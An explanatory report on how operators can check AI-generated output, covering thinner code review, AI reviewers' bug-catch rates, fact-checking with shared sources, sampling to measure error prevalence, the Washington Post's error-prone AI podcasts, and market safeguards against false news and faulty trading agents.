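Reviewers can keep up with a rising volume of work by checking less of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. Total pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

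The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without writing anything doubled.

Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge, 90% of the changes that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by having more changes bypass that queue.

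*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific users may explain it. For accounts that run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

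### Whether reversions measure the quality of review

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly at the company He and colleagues studied, despite the thinner review there. If reviewers were missing many more serious errors, one might expect developers to undo more changes. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out defects, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain.

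A steady reversion rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching the same share of errors as before, because the rate also depends on how many errors the authors make. If 10% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 4% of all changes go out with an error. If better AI tools cut the initial error rate to 6.7% and reviewers catch only 40%, about 4% of changes still go out with an error, so the reversion rate would stay the same even though review has become much worse.

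Someone has to notice an error before anyone can reverse it. Even then, developers may repair it with a new change instead. At the company studied, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks, but defects can take longer than that to surface.

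The number of reversions per developer rose by 40%. Their share of all changes fell only because other changes grew faster. Customers affected by faulty releases may care more about how many there are than about their share of a growing total.

### AI models as reviewers

A more direct measure is to trace known bugs back to the changes that introduced them and test whether a reviewer can find them there. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built 1,000 such tests from 98 open-source projects. For bugs that people had found only after release, they found the earlier change that had last touched the lines the fix altered. They then gave AI reviewers that change without saying it contained a bug.

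In its five most serious comments, the best model identified 71.9% of the bugs, up from a comparable figure of 47.7% five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before release and 64.2% of those that people found only later. If a human reviewer catches 60% of errors and an AI then catches 64% of the rest, together they catch about 86%. But the tests include only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the rate for undiscovered ones could be lower. Scores also dropped sharply on one large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some AI reviewers trusted misleading descriptions of what a change did.

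The tests by Yang and colleagues measure how many bugs a reviewer finds, but not how often it objects to good code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when AI reviewers saw longer records of how a piece of work had been done, they still caught nearly all the visible errors, but the rate at which they rejected correct work rose by 21 percentage points.

News claims are harder to check than code because no program can test them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict how the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale. They scored the models with macro F1, which balances missed and false matches for each rating and averages the results across all six. Models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

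Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that having models reason through a problem before answering raised their scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

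The comparison favours the curated evidence because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the database covered every claim in the test. A model could succeed by finding the right summary and copying the rating. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier. Still, the result supports giving a checker good evidence instead of just a more capable model. But breaking stories usually haven't been fact-checked yet, and Stanford warns that performance on them could be worse.

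People and models may judge claims more accurately together than alone. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, an AI model alone judged 71% of the newer claims correctly. Depending on their education, people with web search got between 72% and 82% right, and people with both web search and the model got between 77% and 87%.

### When the checker reads the same page

An automatic checker can fail because it relies on the same source as the model it checks. If a chatbot repeats a false report that a bridge has closed, a second model may run its own search, find the same report and approve the answer. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but still 20% if they always missed the same errors.

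Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) found in *Retrieved but Not Read* that different models tend to fail on the same questions. They tested 225 facts that had recently changed. For seven of the nine types of failure, models working from a fixed set of search results were more likely to fail on a question if an OpenAI model using its own search had failed on it. In August 2026, they asked an OpenAI model whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but the model ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website.

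The problem arises partly because models often rely on the short extracts in search results. With the fixed results, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. In a test of 50 outdated claims about sport, one model endorsed 14 when it had to find the right page itself and none when the researchers gave it that page. A smaller model improved less, from 16 wrong endorsements out of 49 to eight.

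A checker should therefore open the pages it relies on and look for evidence that the writer didn't use. If it finds none, it can mark the claim as unconfirmed instead of approving it.

### Checking text as the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so an operator has to decide when to run the check. The system can hold the whole answer until it passes, release it in checked chunks, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the check fails. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model writes 300 words in ten seconds and each check takes one second:

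| Method | Wait for the first words | Unchecked words the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 11 seconds | None |
| Release chunks of 60 words | 3 seconds | None |
| Show now, withdraw later | Almost none | Up to 300 |

Chunks look like the best compromise. Reading a 60-word chunk takes about 15 seconds, so the user never has to wait after the first one. But a checker that sees one chunk at a time can miss errors that depend on the rest of the answer. For example, the user might read a death toll in the first chunk before the fourth shows that the figure comes from a different earthquake.

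More checks also mean more false alarms. If the checker wrongly stops 1% of correct texts, whatever their length, holding the whole answer for one check interrupts 1% of correct answers. Checking it in five chunks interrupts 4.9%, if the false alarms are independent.

Showing an answer before review and withdrawing it if the reviewer finds an error lets the user start soonest, but someone who has copied a phone number or closed the page may never notice the withdrawal. Withdrawing the answer also can't undo anything an agent has already done.

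One second isn't long enough for new research. Even Fu and colleagues' fast system for health notes needed almost two minutes. A check during writing can therefore do little more than compare the text with pages the system has already retrieved, which doesn't solve the problem of shared sources. Some errors are easier to prevent before the model answers. Walters and colleagues repeated the full question each time a model opened a page, which corrected 41 of 157 failed checks (26%). The share ranged from 4.5% to 57.1% depending on the model.

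### What a catch rate is worth

The earlier loss model assumed that reviewers catch every error. Now suppose they catch a share *c*. If they review after release, the errors they catch do harm until the review ends, and those they miss do all of their harm. The average loss per item is

*pH*(*cf* + 1 − *c*).

If they check first, the true items lose their early views, and the missed errors do harm only after the review:

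(1 − *p*)*Bf* + *p*(1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)*H*.

Subtracting the second loss from the first leaves *pHf* − (1 − *p*)*Bf*, the same comparison as before, so the catch rate doesn't affect the choice between the two. It does determine how much any review is worth. The table uses the earlier figures (*p* = 10%, *H* = 20*B* and *f* = 75%) and three catch rates, the lowest of which is the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed hidden defects:

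| Policy | *c* = 100% | *c* = 60% | *c* = 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and never review | 2*B* | 2*B* | 2*B* |
| Release, then review | 1.5*B* | 1.7*B* | 1.81*B* |
| Check first | 0.675*B* | 0.875*B* | 0.98*B* |
| Never publish | 0.9*B* | 0.9*B* | 0.9*B* |

With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing after release prevents only 0.3*B* of the 2*B* loss. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent 0.5*B*, because three-quarters of the harm occurs before the review ends.

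The choice in the last row does depend on the catch rate. If reviewers catch less than 55% of the errors, the items they approve are still too unreliable to publish, and the operator should abstain until it has better reviewers or better sources.

False alarms also reduce the value of review. If reviewers reject an extra 21% of true items, as the AI reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy* did when they saw longer records, the added loss is 0.21 × 0.9*B* × 0.25, or about 0.05*B*. This cancels almost all the benefit of raising the catch rate by ten points.

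Whether a quick or a careful review is better depends on whether it happens before or after release. Suppose a careful review takes four hours and catches 60% of the errors, while a quick one takes one hour and catches 30%. If views halve every two hours, the quick review prevents more harm after release (0.42*B* compared with 0.3*B*) because more of the views are still to come when it finishes. Before release, the careful review leads to a smaller loss (0.875*B* compared with 1.25*B*) because the quick one lets more errors through before most readers have seen them.

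## Measuring errors in unreviewed output by sampling

The calculations so far have used an assumed error rate, but a real operator has to measure it, whichever of the four positions it takes. An operator that releases answers at once needs the rate to know whether the errors outweigh the benefits. One that checks first can count the errors its reviewers catch, but has to recheck some approved answers to estimate how many they miss. Fixed holds and tiered review can also let items through unchecked, so an operator using either has to sample the unchecked items too.

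*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes sampling as the only practical way to estimate how many violations remain visible on a platform, because nobody can check everything. The sample has to be random and include items that nobody has complained about.

### What complaints and flags leave out

In a small check of chatbot conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found at least one error in nine of the 12 responses that made factual claims. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number that was slightly off. Users didn't always notice them, and two preferred the response with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. User complaints therefore miss some errors and are sometimes about correct answers.

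The number of complaints can also change when the error rate doesn't. If users report 2% of errors one month and 4% the next, complaints double even though the system is no worse. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe daily sampling at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They found that confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with how much rule-breaking content people saw.

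Flagged items are also a poor guide to unflagged ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91%. This figure covers only posts Meta acted on, so it doesn't measure how many violations Meta missed.

### Counting views instead of items

Prevalence is the share of all output, or of all views, that is wrong or breaks a rule. Meta and YouTube both estimate it by views. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring pollutants in the air. The company labels a sample of the content people saw, and a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views. The estimate includes rule-breaking posts that people saw before review, that reviewers wrongly left up, or that nobody ever flagged.

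YouTube calls its measure the Violative View Rate. It is the estimated percentage of views in a quarter that went to videos breaking the site's rules, excluding spam. The table combines figures from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* with Meta's latest report:

| Measure | Earlier share of views | Later share of views |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all rules except spam | 0.63–0.72% (late 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (late 2024) |
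| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (late 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (late 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (late 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |

A company that counts removed items and judges its performance by the typical one can overlook most of the exposure. YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos in the last quarter of 2024, and Google reports that 80% of them had ten views or fewer. Together, that 80% had at most 24 million views. Only 1.3% of the removed videos had more than 10,000 views each, but together they had over 1.2 billion.

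A count of removals is also hard to interpret by itself. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. A rise in that number could come from more bad uploads or better detection.

Most chatbot answers have one reader, so a random sample of answers is also a sample of views. A random sample of source pages doesn't account for how many answers use each page. If one false page is used in 10,000 answers and 99 accurate pages are used in 100 answers each, only 1% of the pages are false, but about half of the answers rely on the false one.

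Measured prevalence can also change when reviewers' methods or the content rules change. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and working methods that affected how they labelled the sample. YouTube's rate rose slightly after the company tightened its rules on gambling content in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. An operator can separate changes in measurement from changes in the content itself by having reviewers judge an old sample again under the new rules.

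### Finding errors and measuring them

Random sampling can give riskier kinds of items a higher chance of selection, which is called risk-based sampling. Its usefulness depends on whether the operator wants to find errors or measure how common they are.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers in a day. Of these, 5,000 are high-risk and 4% of them are wrong, while 95,000 are low-risk and 0.2% are wrong. That makes 200 errors in the small group and 190 in the large one, or 0.39% overall. The operator can afford 1,000 checks. The table shows how many errors it can expect to find and the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimated rate will typically be from the true one:

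| Sample | High-risk checks | Low-risk checks | Errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 50 | about 950 | 4 | 0.20 points |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 21 | 0.19 points |
| Best split for measuring | 188 | 812 | 9 | 0.17 points |
| High-risk only | 1,000 | 0 | 40 | No overall estimate |

The even split finds five times as many errors as the uniform sample but estimates the overall error rate hardly any better. Its estimate for high-risk answers is much better, but these are only 5% of all answers. Almost half of the errors are in low-risk answers, and the even split includes fewer of those answers than the uniform sample does.

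The operator can measure the rate most precisely with Neyman allocation, a standard rule that *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets out. It makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a group with error rate *p*. The products are 5,000 × 0.196 = 980 for the high-risk group and 95,000 × 0.0447 = 4,244 for the low-risk group, so the high-risk group should get 980/5,224 of the checks, or about 19%.

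An operator that wants examples to fix or to train its software on should check mostly high-risk answers. An operator deciding whether answers can acceptably be released without review should use a split close to the one in the third row. A single sample can serve both purposes, but it will serve each less well than a sample designed for that purpose.

### Weighting the results

In the even split, 21 of the 1,000 checked answers are wrong. An operator that simply divided the two would report an error rate of 2.1%, more than five times the true one. To remove this bias, it has to divide each error by the chance that the answer had of being in the sample:

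*estimated rate* = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ over all checked answers.

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *y*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *π*ᵢ is its chance of selection. In the even split, the operator selects one in ten high-risk answers and one in 190 low-risk ones. Each high-risk error found in the sample therefore counts as ten errors, and each low-risk error as 190. The expected total is 20 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 390, which gives the correct rate of 0.39%.

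The weights also make the even split imprecise. The estimate falls to about 0.20% if the sample contains no low-risk errors, which would happen more than a third of the time, and rises to 0.58% if it contains two.

Pinterest selects each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. For three kinds of violation, this made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying by the score also made the estimate's margin of error about 46% narrower. But raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because the sample concentrated on the riskiest items and contained too few of the ordinary items that most people see.

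A poor risk score harms sampling much less than it harms tiered review. A false answer that the score wrongly rates as safe still has some chance of selection, and the weight corrects for that small chance. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse in their simulation, the margin of error grew by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. This protection is lost if any item has no chance of selection, so Pinterest adds a small constant to every score.

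### Choosing the split without knowing the error rates

The best way to divide checks among groups depends on the error rates the operator is trying to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) first checks a small pilot sample, usually ten items from each group, and uses the results to divide the remaining checks. It adds half a correct item and half an error to each pilot's counts, so that a group with no errors in its pilot doesn't appear perfectly safe.

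Pilot samples of ten are too small when errors are as rare as in the chatbot example. About 65% of the time, neither pilot would find an error. The two groups would then look equally risky, and the operator would divide the remaining checks in proportion to group size, which is almost the same as sampling uniformly. Earlier days' results are a better guide when errors are rare.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube divides views into four groups by risk score, with a fifth group for videos without a score. Each day, YouTube adjusts the number of checks in each group according to the violation rates of the previous 90 days. In Barnett's illustration, with 4,000 checks a day, the lowest-risk group has 80% of the views but gets about half of the checks, while the highest-risk group has 1% of the views and gets 6% of the checks. Google paid for the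 assessment, and Barnett, a statistician at MIT, did not see the underlying data.

The gain from a better split can be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared several ways to divide checks among groups. Splitting them equally or by group size reduced the average squared error of the estimate by about 9% compared with uniform sampling, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%. In the chatbot example, the reduction is 30%, so the operator could match the uniform sample's precision with about 700 checks.

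Automatic scores can also misdirect the checks. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that using the scores to divide checks among groups of items helps when they reflect how much human judgements vary within each group. For one system, people judged only 77% of the highest-scoring items positively, so an operator that treated high scores as certain would have checked too few of those items.

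### When a sample finds nothing

If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a rule for such cases. After *n* operations without a certain complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*, if *n* is above 30.

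The more harm an error does, the more items the operator has to check without finding one. If a false item does 20 times as much harm as a true one does good, as assumed earlier, the error rate has to be below 4.8%, and about 62 checks without an error would be enough to show that it is. If a false item does 10,000 times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the operator needs about 30,000 checks without an error.

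A sample with no errors is even weaker evidence about small groups within it. If 15 of the 300 answers were in Hindi, the error rate in Hindi could still be as high as 18%. An operator with reason to suspect a problem in Hindi, such as the Stanford audit's results, has to sample more Hindi answers.

Large platforms have the same difficulty with rare violations. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which reviewers labelled about 1,000 items a day for each group of rules. Some violations occurred in only one item in 10,000 or 100,000, so on many days the sample contained none, even though the platform chose the items carefully. For these rules, the platform reported an upper limit on the rate instead of zero.

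### Mistakes by the checkers

When errors are rare, a checker's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose that checkers catch 90% of the errors in the chatbot example but also mark 0.5% of correct answers as wrong. The measured rate is then

0.9 × 0.39% + 0.005 × 99.61% = 0.85%,

more than twice the true rate. Checking more answers wouldn't help, because the larger sample would have the same bias.

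An operator that knows how often its checkers err can correct the result. If *r* is the share of errors they catch and *f* is the share of correct answers they wrongly mark, the true rate is

(*measured rate* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

In the example, this gives (0.85% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%), or 0.39%. To estimate *r* and *f*, more careful reviewers have to recheck part of the same random sample.

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, which takes about a fifteenth of the time human review does. People check a random subset of the model's labels. The company concentrates on reducing false alarms because, when violations are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed violations do. For AI answers, missed errors may be the greater danger if the checker relies on the same sources as the chatbot.

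### Sampling by the age of the story

Error rates measured in quiet periods can greatly underestimate the error rate during breaking news. Violent and graphic content's share of Facebook views was about a third higher in spring 2026 than in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise to real-world events. An AI system is likely to face a similar change during a major event, because people ask about facts that nobody has settled yet.

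Public tests can miss these errors. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on recent news, tells question writers to avoid facts that are likely to change, such as the number of victims. In the Stanford audit, Suzgun and colleagues found that average accuracy varied little from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. But each day's average covered 150 questions on many subjects, so it could have hidden a much higher error rate on one developing story.

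An operator can prepare by measuring the error rate separately for stories of different ages. In this invented example, the system is equally accurate on both days at each age:

| Age of the story | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of all answers, quiet day | Share of all answers, breaking-news day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 15% | 2% | 25% |
| 1–24 hours | 4% | 18% | 25% |
| Over 24 hours | 1% | 80% | 50% |

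The overall error rate is 1.8% on the quiet day and 5.3% on the breaking-news day. It crosses the 4.8% threshold only because more people ask about new stories.

A uniform sample of 1,000 answers from the quiet day would include about 20 on stories less than an hour old. With so few, the estimated error rate of 15% for that group would have a standard error of eight points, making it almost useless. Checking 300 answers in the group would reduce the standard error to about two points. The operator could then weight the error rate for each age group by its new share of answers and predict an overall rate of about 5.3% as soon as the mix of questions changed, before anyone had checked the new answers.

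The operator still has to check that prediction, because an unusual event may also make answers worse at every age. A small sample can be enough when the error rate is high. If reviewers find 15 errors in 100 answers during the first hour, the true rate is probably between 9% and 23%, well above the threshold. At a minute per answer, two reviewers could check all 100 within the hour.

Averages over long periods are unsuitable for detecting short rises in the error rate. In Barnett's illustration, the violation rate is 0.20% of views. If it doubled for three days, the quarterly average would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error YouTube achieved. Barnett suggests that YouTube compare averages over several periods, including 30 days, because a 90-day average may not reflect a fast change. Torabi and colleagues treat 30 days as the longest useful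 period, since a longer one would hide sharp rises.

New items also need to be eligible for sampling, even if software has not scored them yet. YouTube puts videos without a score in a separate group, which includes those uploaded shortly before sampling. Pinterest gives unscored items a typical score for the day so that they can still be selected.

Reviewers may be unable to judge a new answer immediately because the facts are still unsettled. The operator should save the answer with its time and sources, then have reviewers judge it twice, first against what reliable sources reported at the time and later against what turned out to be true. If officials had confirmed 40 deaths at noon and 65 by evening, a noon answer of "40 confirmed so far" was correct, but "40 people died" was not. YouTube similarly waits 14 days after a quarter ends before calculating the final rate, which gives reviewers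 time to correct mistakes.

### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

Even a very high measured failure rate may not stop a release. In December 2025, the Washington Post launched Your Personal Podcast, which uses AI to make audio news briefings on topics each listener chooses. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the product team had built an algorithm to score the podcasts on factual accuracy, attribution, tone and how engaging they were.

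The Post also asked testers to decide whether scripts were fit to publish. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of tests. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product review team still recommended releasing the feature with a label stating that it was unfinished and could make errors.

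*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations less than 48 hours after the launch. Some podcasts had also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. One editor called for the Post to withdraw the tool immediately. The Post replied that the tool was a beta, or test version, and kept it running, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. In May 2026, *Behind the AI in the Newsroom*, from Me, Myself, and AI, still listed personalised podcasts among the Post's experiments.

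The test results probably overstate the share of harmful scripts, because the Post had told testers to fail a script when in doubt, and a script could fail for something less serious than an invented quotation. But even if only half of the failed scripts would have misled listeners, between 34% and 42% of all scripts would be misleading. Under the earlier model, releasing scripts at the 34% rate is worthwhile only if a misleading one does less than about twice as much harm as a good one does good. At 42%, the limit is about 1.4 times. A newspaper that publishes invented quotations under its own name surely risks more harm than that.

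The Post had the measurement it needed, but apparently had not set a failure rate that would automatically prevent the launch. A company can set such a limit before testing, so that a disappointing result is harder to explain away. It might, for example, require evidence that no more than 5% of scripts contain an invented quotation. Finding no invented quotations in about 60 randomly chosen scripts would meet that standard.

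## When the system acts on live data instead of reporting it

A trade, payment, booking or sent message can do all its harm as soon as the system acts, as can installing a malicious package. A correction an hour later doesn't recover money already lost. By contrast, a newspaper that withdraws a faulty podcast at least protects people who haven't listened yet.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. A hotel may allow free cancellation, and a bank may refund a disputed card payment. But someone who sells shares at a bad price can only buy them back at the current price, and a sender can't undo a message that the recipient has already read.

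Brokers including Robinhood, IG Group and eToro now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. People and programs have long traded on false reports.

### An old bankruptcy story

In December 2002, the Chicago Tribune reported the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. Almost six years later, the article appeared in a list of popular stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google's crawler found it early on Sunday 7 September 2008. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) explains that the article had no dateline and the page showed that day's date, so Google News indexed it as new.

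The story then sat online for about 33 hours, by the Columbia Journalism Review's count, without doing any harm. On Monday at 10:53 a.m., an employee of a financial information firm who was searching for recent bankruptcies sent a summary of it to Bloomberg's terminals, which many traders use. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reports that United's shares, then trading at $11.85, began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00. The drop cut the company's market value by about $1.2 billion.

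Nasdaq halted trading in United's shares at about 11:07, when the price had already climbed back to around $8. Bloomberg reported United's denial at 11:16, and trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25. The shares closed down 11.2%. They took about a week to return to the level that the researchers' model predicted from oil prices, other airlines and the wider market.

The process lacked a check on the article's date. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, which was a strong clue to its date. A one-day hold on new pages would not have helped, because nobody examined the story during the 33 hours it was online.

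The rebound didn't help people who had already sold. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Nasdaq let every trade between 10:55 and 11:08 stand and allowed no appeal. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $3,000 for shares that were worth about $11,250 when trading resumed. The buyer gained what the seller lost, so the $1.2 billion doesn't measure the total harm.

### The hacked AP account

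On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED puts the tweet at 1:07 p.m. and cites a Reuters estimate that the fall in prices cut $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The Dow Jones index lost more than 150 points, or about 1%. AP issued a denial at 1:12, and prices had roughly recovered by about 1:13, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013).

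Traders needed to check the account, because the hackers had bypassed AP's editors and its verification rules couldn't help. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's own news wire. A trading program could have compared the tweet with the wire in well under a second, but it would also have needed to wait a little, since a genuine tweet may appear before the wire story.

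Some traders attributed both the fall and the rebound to automatic trading, according to a Reuters report in the Daily Maverick. Fast programs can spread an error within seconds and react quickly to the correction. The quick reaction limits how long prices stay wrong, but it doesn't compensate anyone who sold at the bottom.

### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

On the morning of 7 April 2025, as markets fell over new American tariffs, a Fox News interviewer asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traces how the exchange became a false headline. At about 10:11, an X account with about 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except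 China. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated it about two minutes later. CNBC then showed the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC.

According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, the S&P 500 gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41 after the White House denied the report. The headline may not explain the whole rise, because the measured period begins three minutes before the first known post of it.

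This time, the missing check was on the source. A trader who saw the claim on X, CNBC and Reuters might have counted three confirmations, although none of them had independent evidence. The person behind the larger X account named Reuters as the source. The interview had been public for more than an hour and a half, so anyone could have compared the headline with Hassett's words. According to PolitiFact, CNBC's reporters did say on air that the White House had not confirmed the news. The network corrected its report within about 20 minutes.

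### Two errors in 2026

In March 2026, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced from his real X account that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war with Iran had largely closed to shipping. The price of American crude oil fell by as much as 19%, Fortune (2026) reported, before the post disappeared and the White House said there had been no escort. In Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026), Wright blames a miscommunication in his department and promises to review its posts personally. Traders could have caught the error only by waiting for separate confirmation, for example from the navy, because checking the post's date, account and source would not have exposed it.

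The month before, Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency, made a costly mistake because it had the wrong information about its own money. An X user asked it for about $300 to pay a medical expense, and it sent 52.4 million tokens, worth about $250,000 on paper. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that this was 1,000 times the number it had intended to send. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* gives the developer's explanation that a crash had erased the agent's memory of its holdings, and it mistook its entire stock of tokens for a new purchase.

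Rechecking the balance might not have been enough, because the agent also had to identify which tokens it could spend. A fixed limit of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped the payment regardless of the agent's conclusions. Users bear the cost of such mistakes, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026).

### How markets limit the damage

Stock markets use automatic controls to limit what a mistaken order can do, rather than checking whether the news behind each order is true. The main American example is the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. Brokers must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes (Federal Register,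 2010). According to SEC staff, this means checking each order's price and size as well as the customer's total exposure.

Limits on order size and on the daily total are both necessary. Suppose a broker allows orders of up to 10,000 shares and a total of $1 million a day. A faulty program that keeps buying 9,000 shares at $12 would pass the size check every time, but the tenth order would take the total to $1.08 million, so the broker's system would reject it.

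The controls work only if brokers set them sensibly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or exempted some types of order from the checks. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken the market access rule, according to Mondaq.

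Exchanges add their own controls, and each costs time in a different way:

| Control | When it applies | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order is sent | The order is too large, too far from the market price or over the customer's total limit | A tiny fraction of a second, or minutes if a person has to examine a rejected order |
| Price bands | A trade would be too far from the recent average price | None inside the band, but usually a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
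| Trading halt | The exchange stops trading in one company or the whole market | Everyone waits, for about 83 minutes in United's case |
| Cancelled trades | The price was clearly wrong | No delay at first, but traders can't be sure a deal is final |

After the United episode, American exchanges introduced price bands, which are generally set 5% or 10% above and below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. A 10% band around $11.85 would at first have blocked any trade in United below about $10.67. Bands would have had little effect on trading after the AP tweet, which moved the main indexes by only about 1%. Market-wide halts would not have stopped the April 2025 surge, because only large falls trigger them.

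A trading halt allows time for a correction to arrive. United's denial came nine minutes into the halt, and when trading resumed, the price was close to its earlier level. But people with good reasons to trade also had to wait, and the halt didn't begin until seven minutes after the price hit its low.

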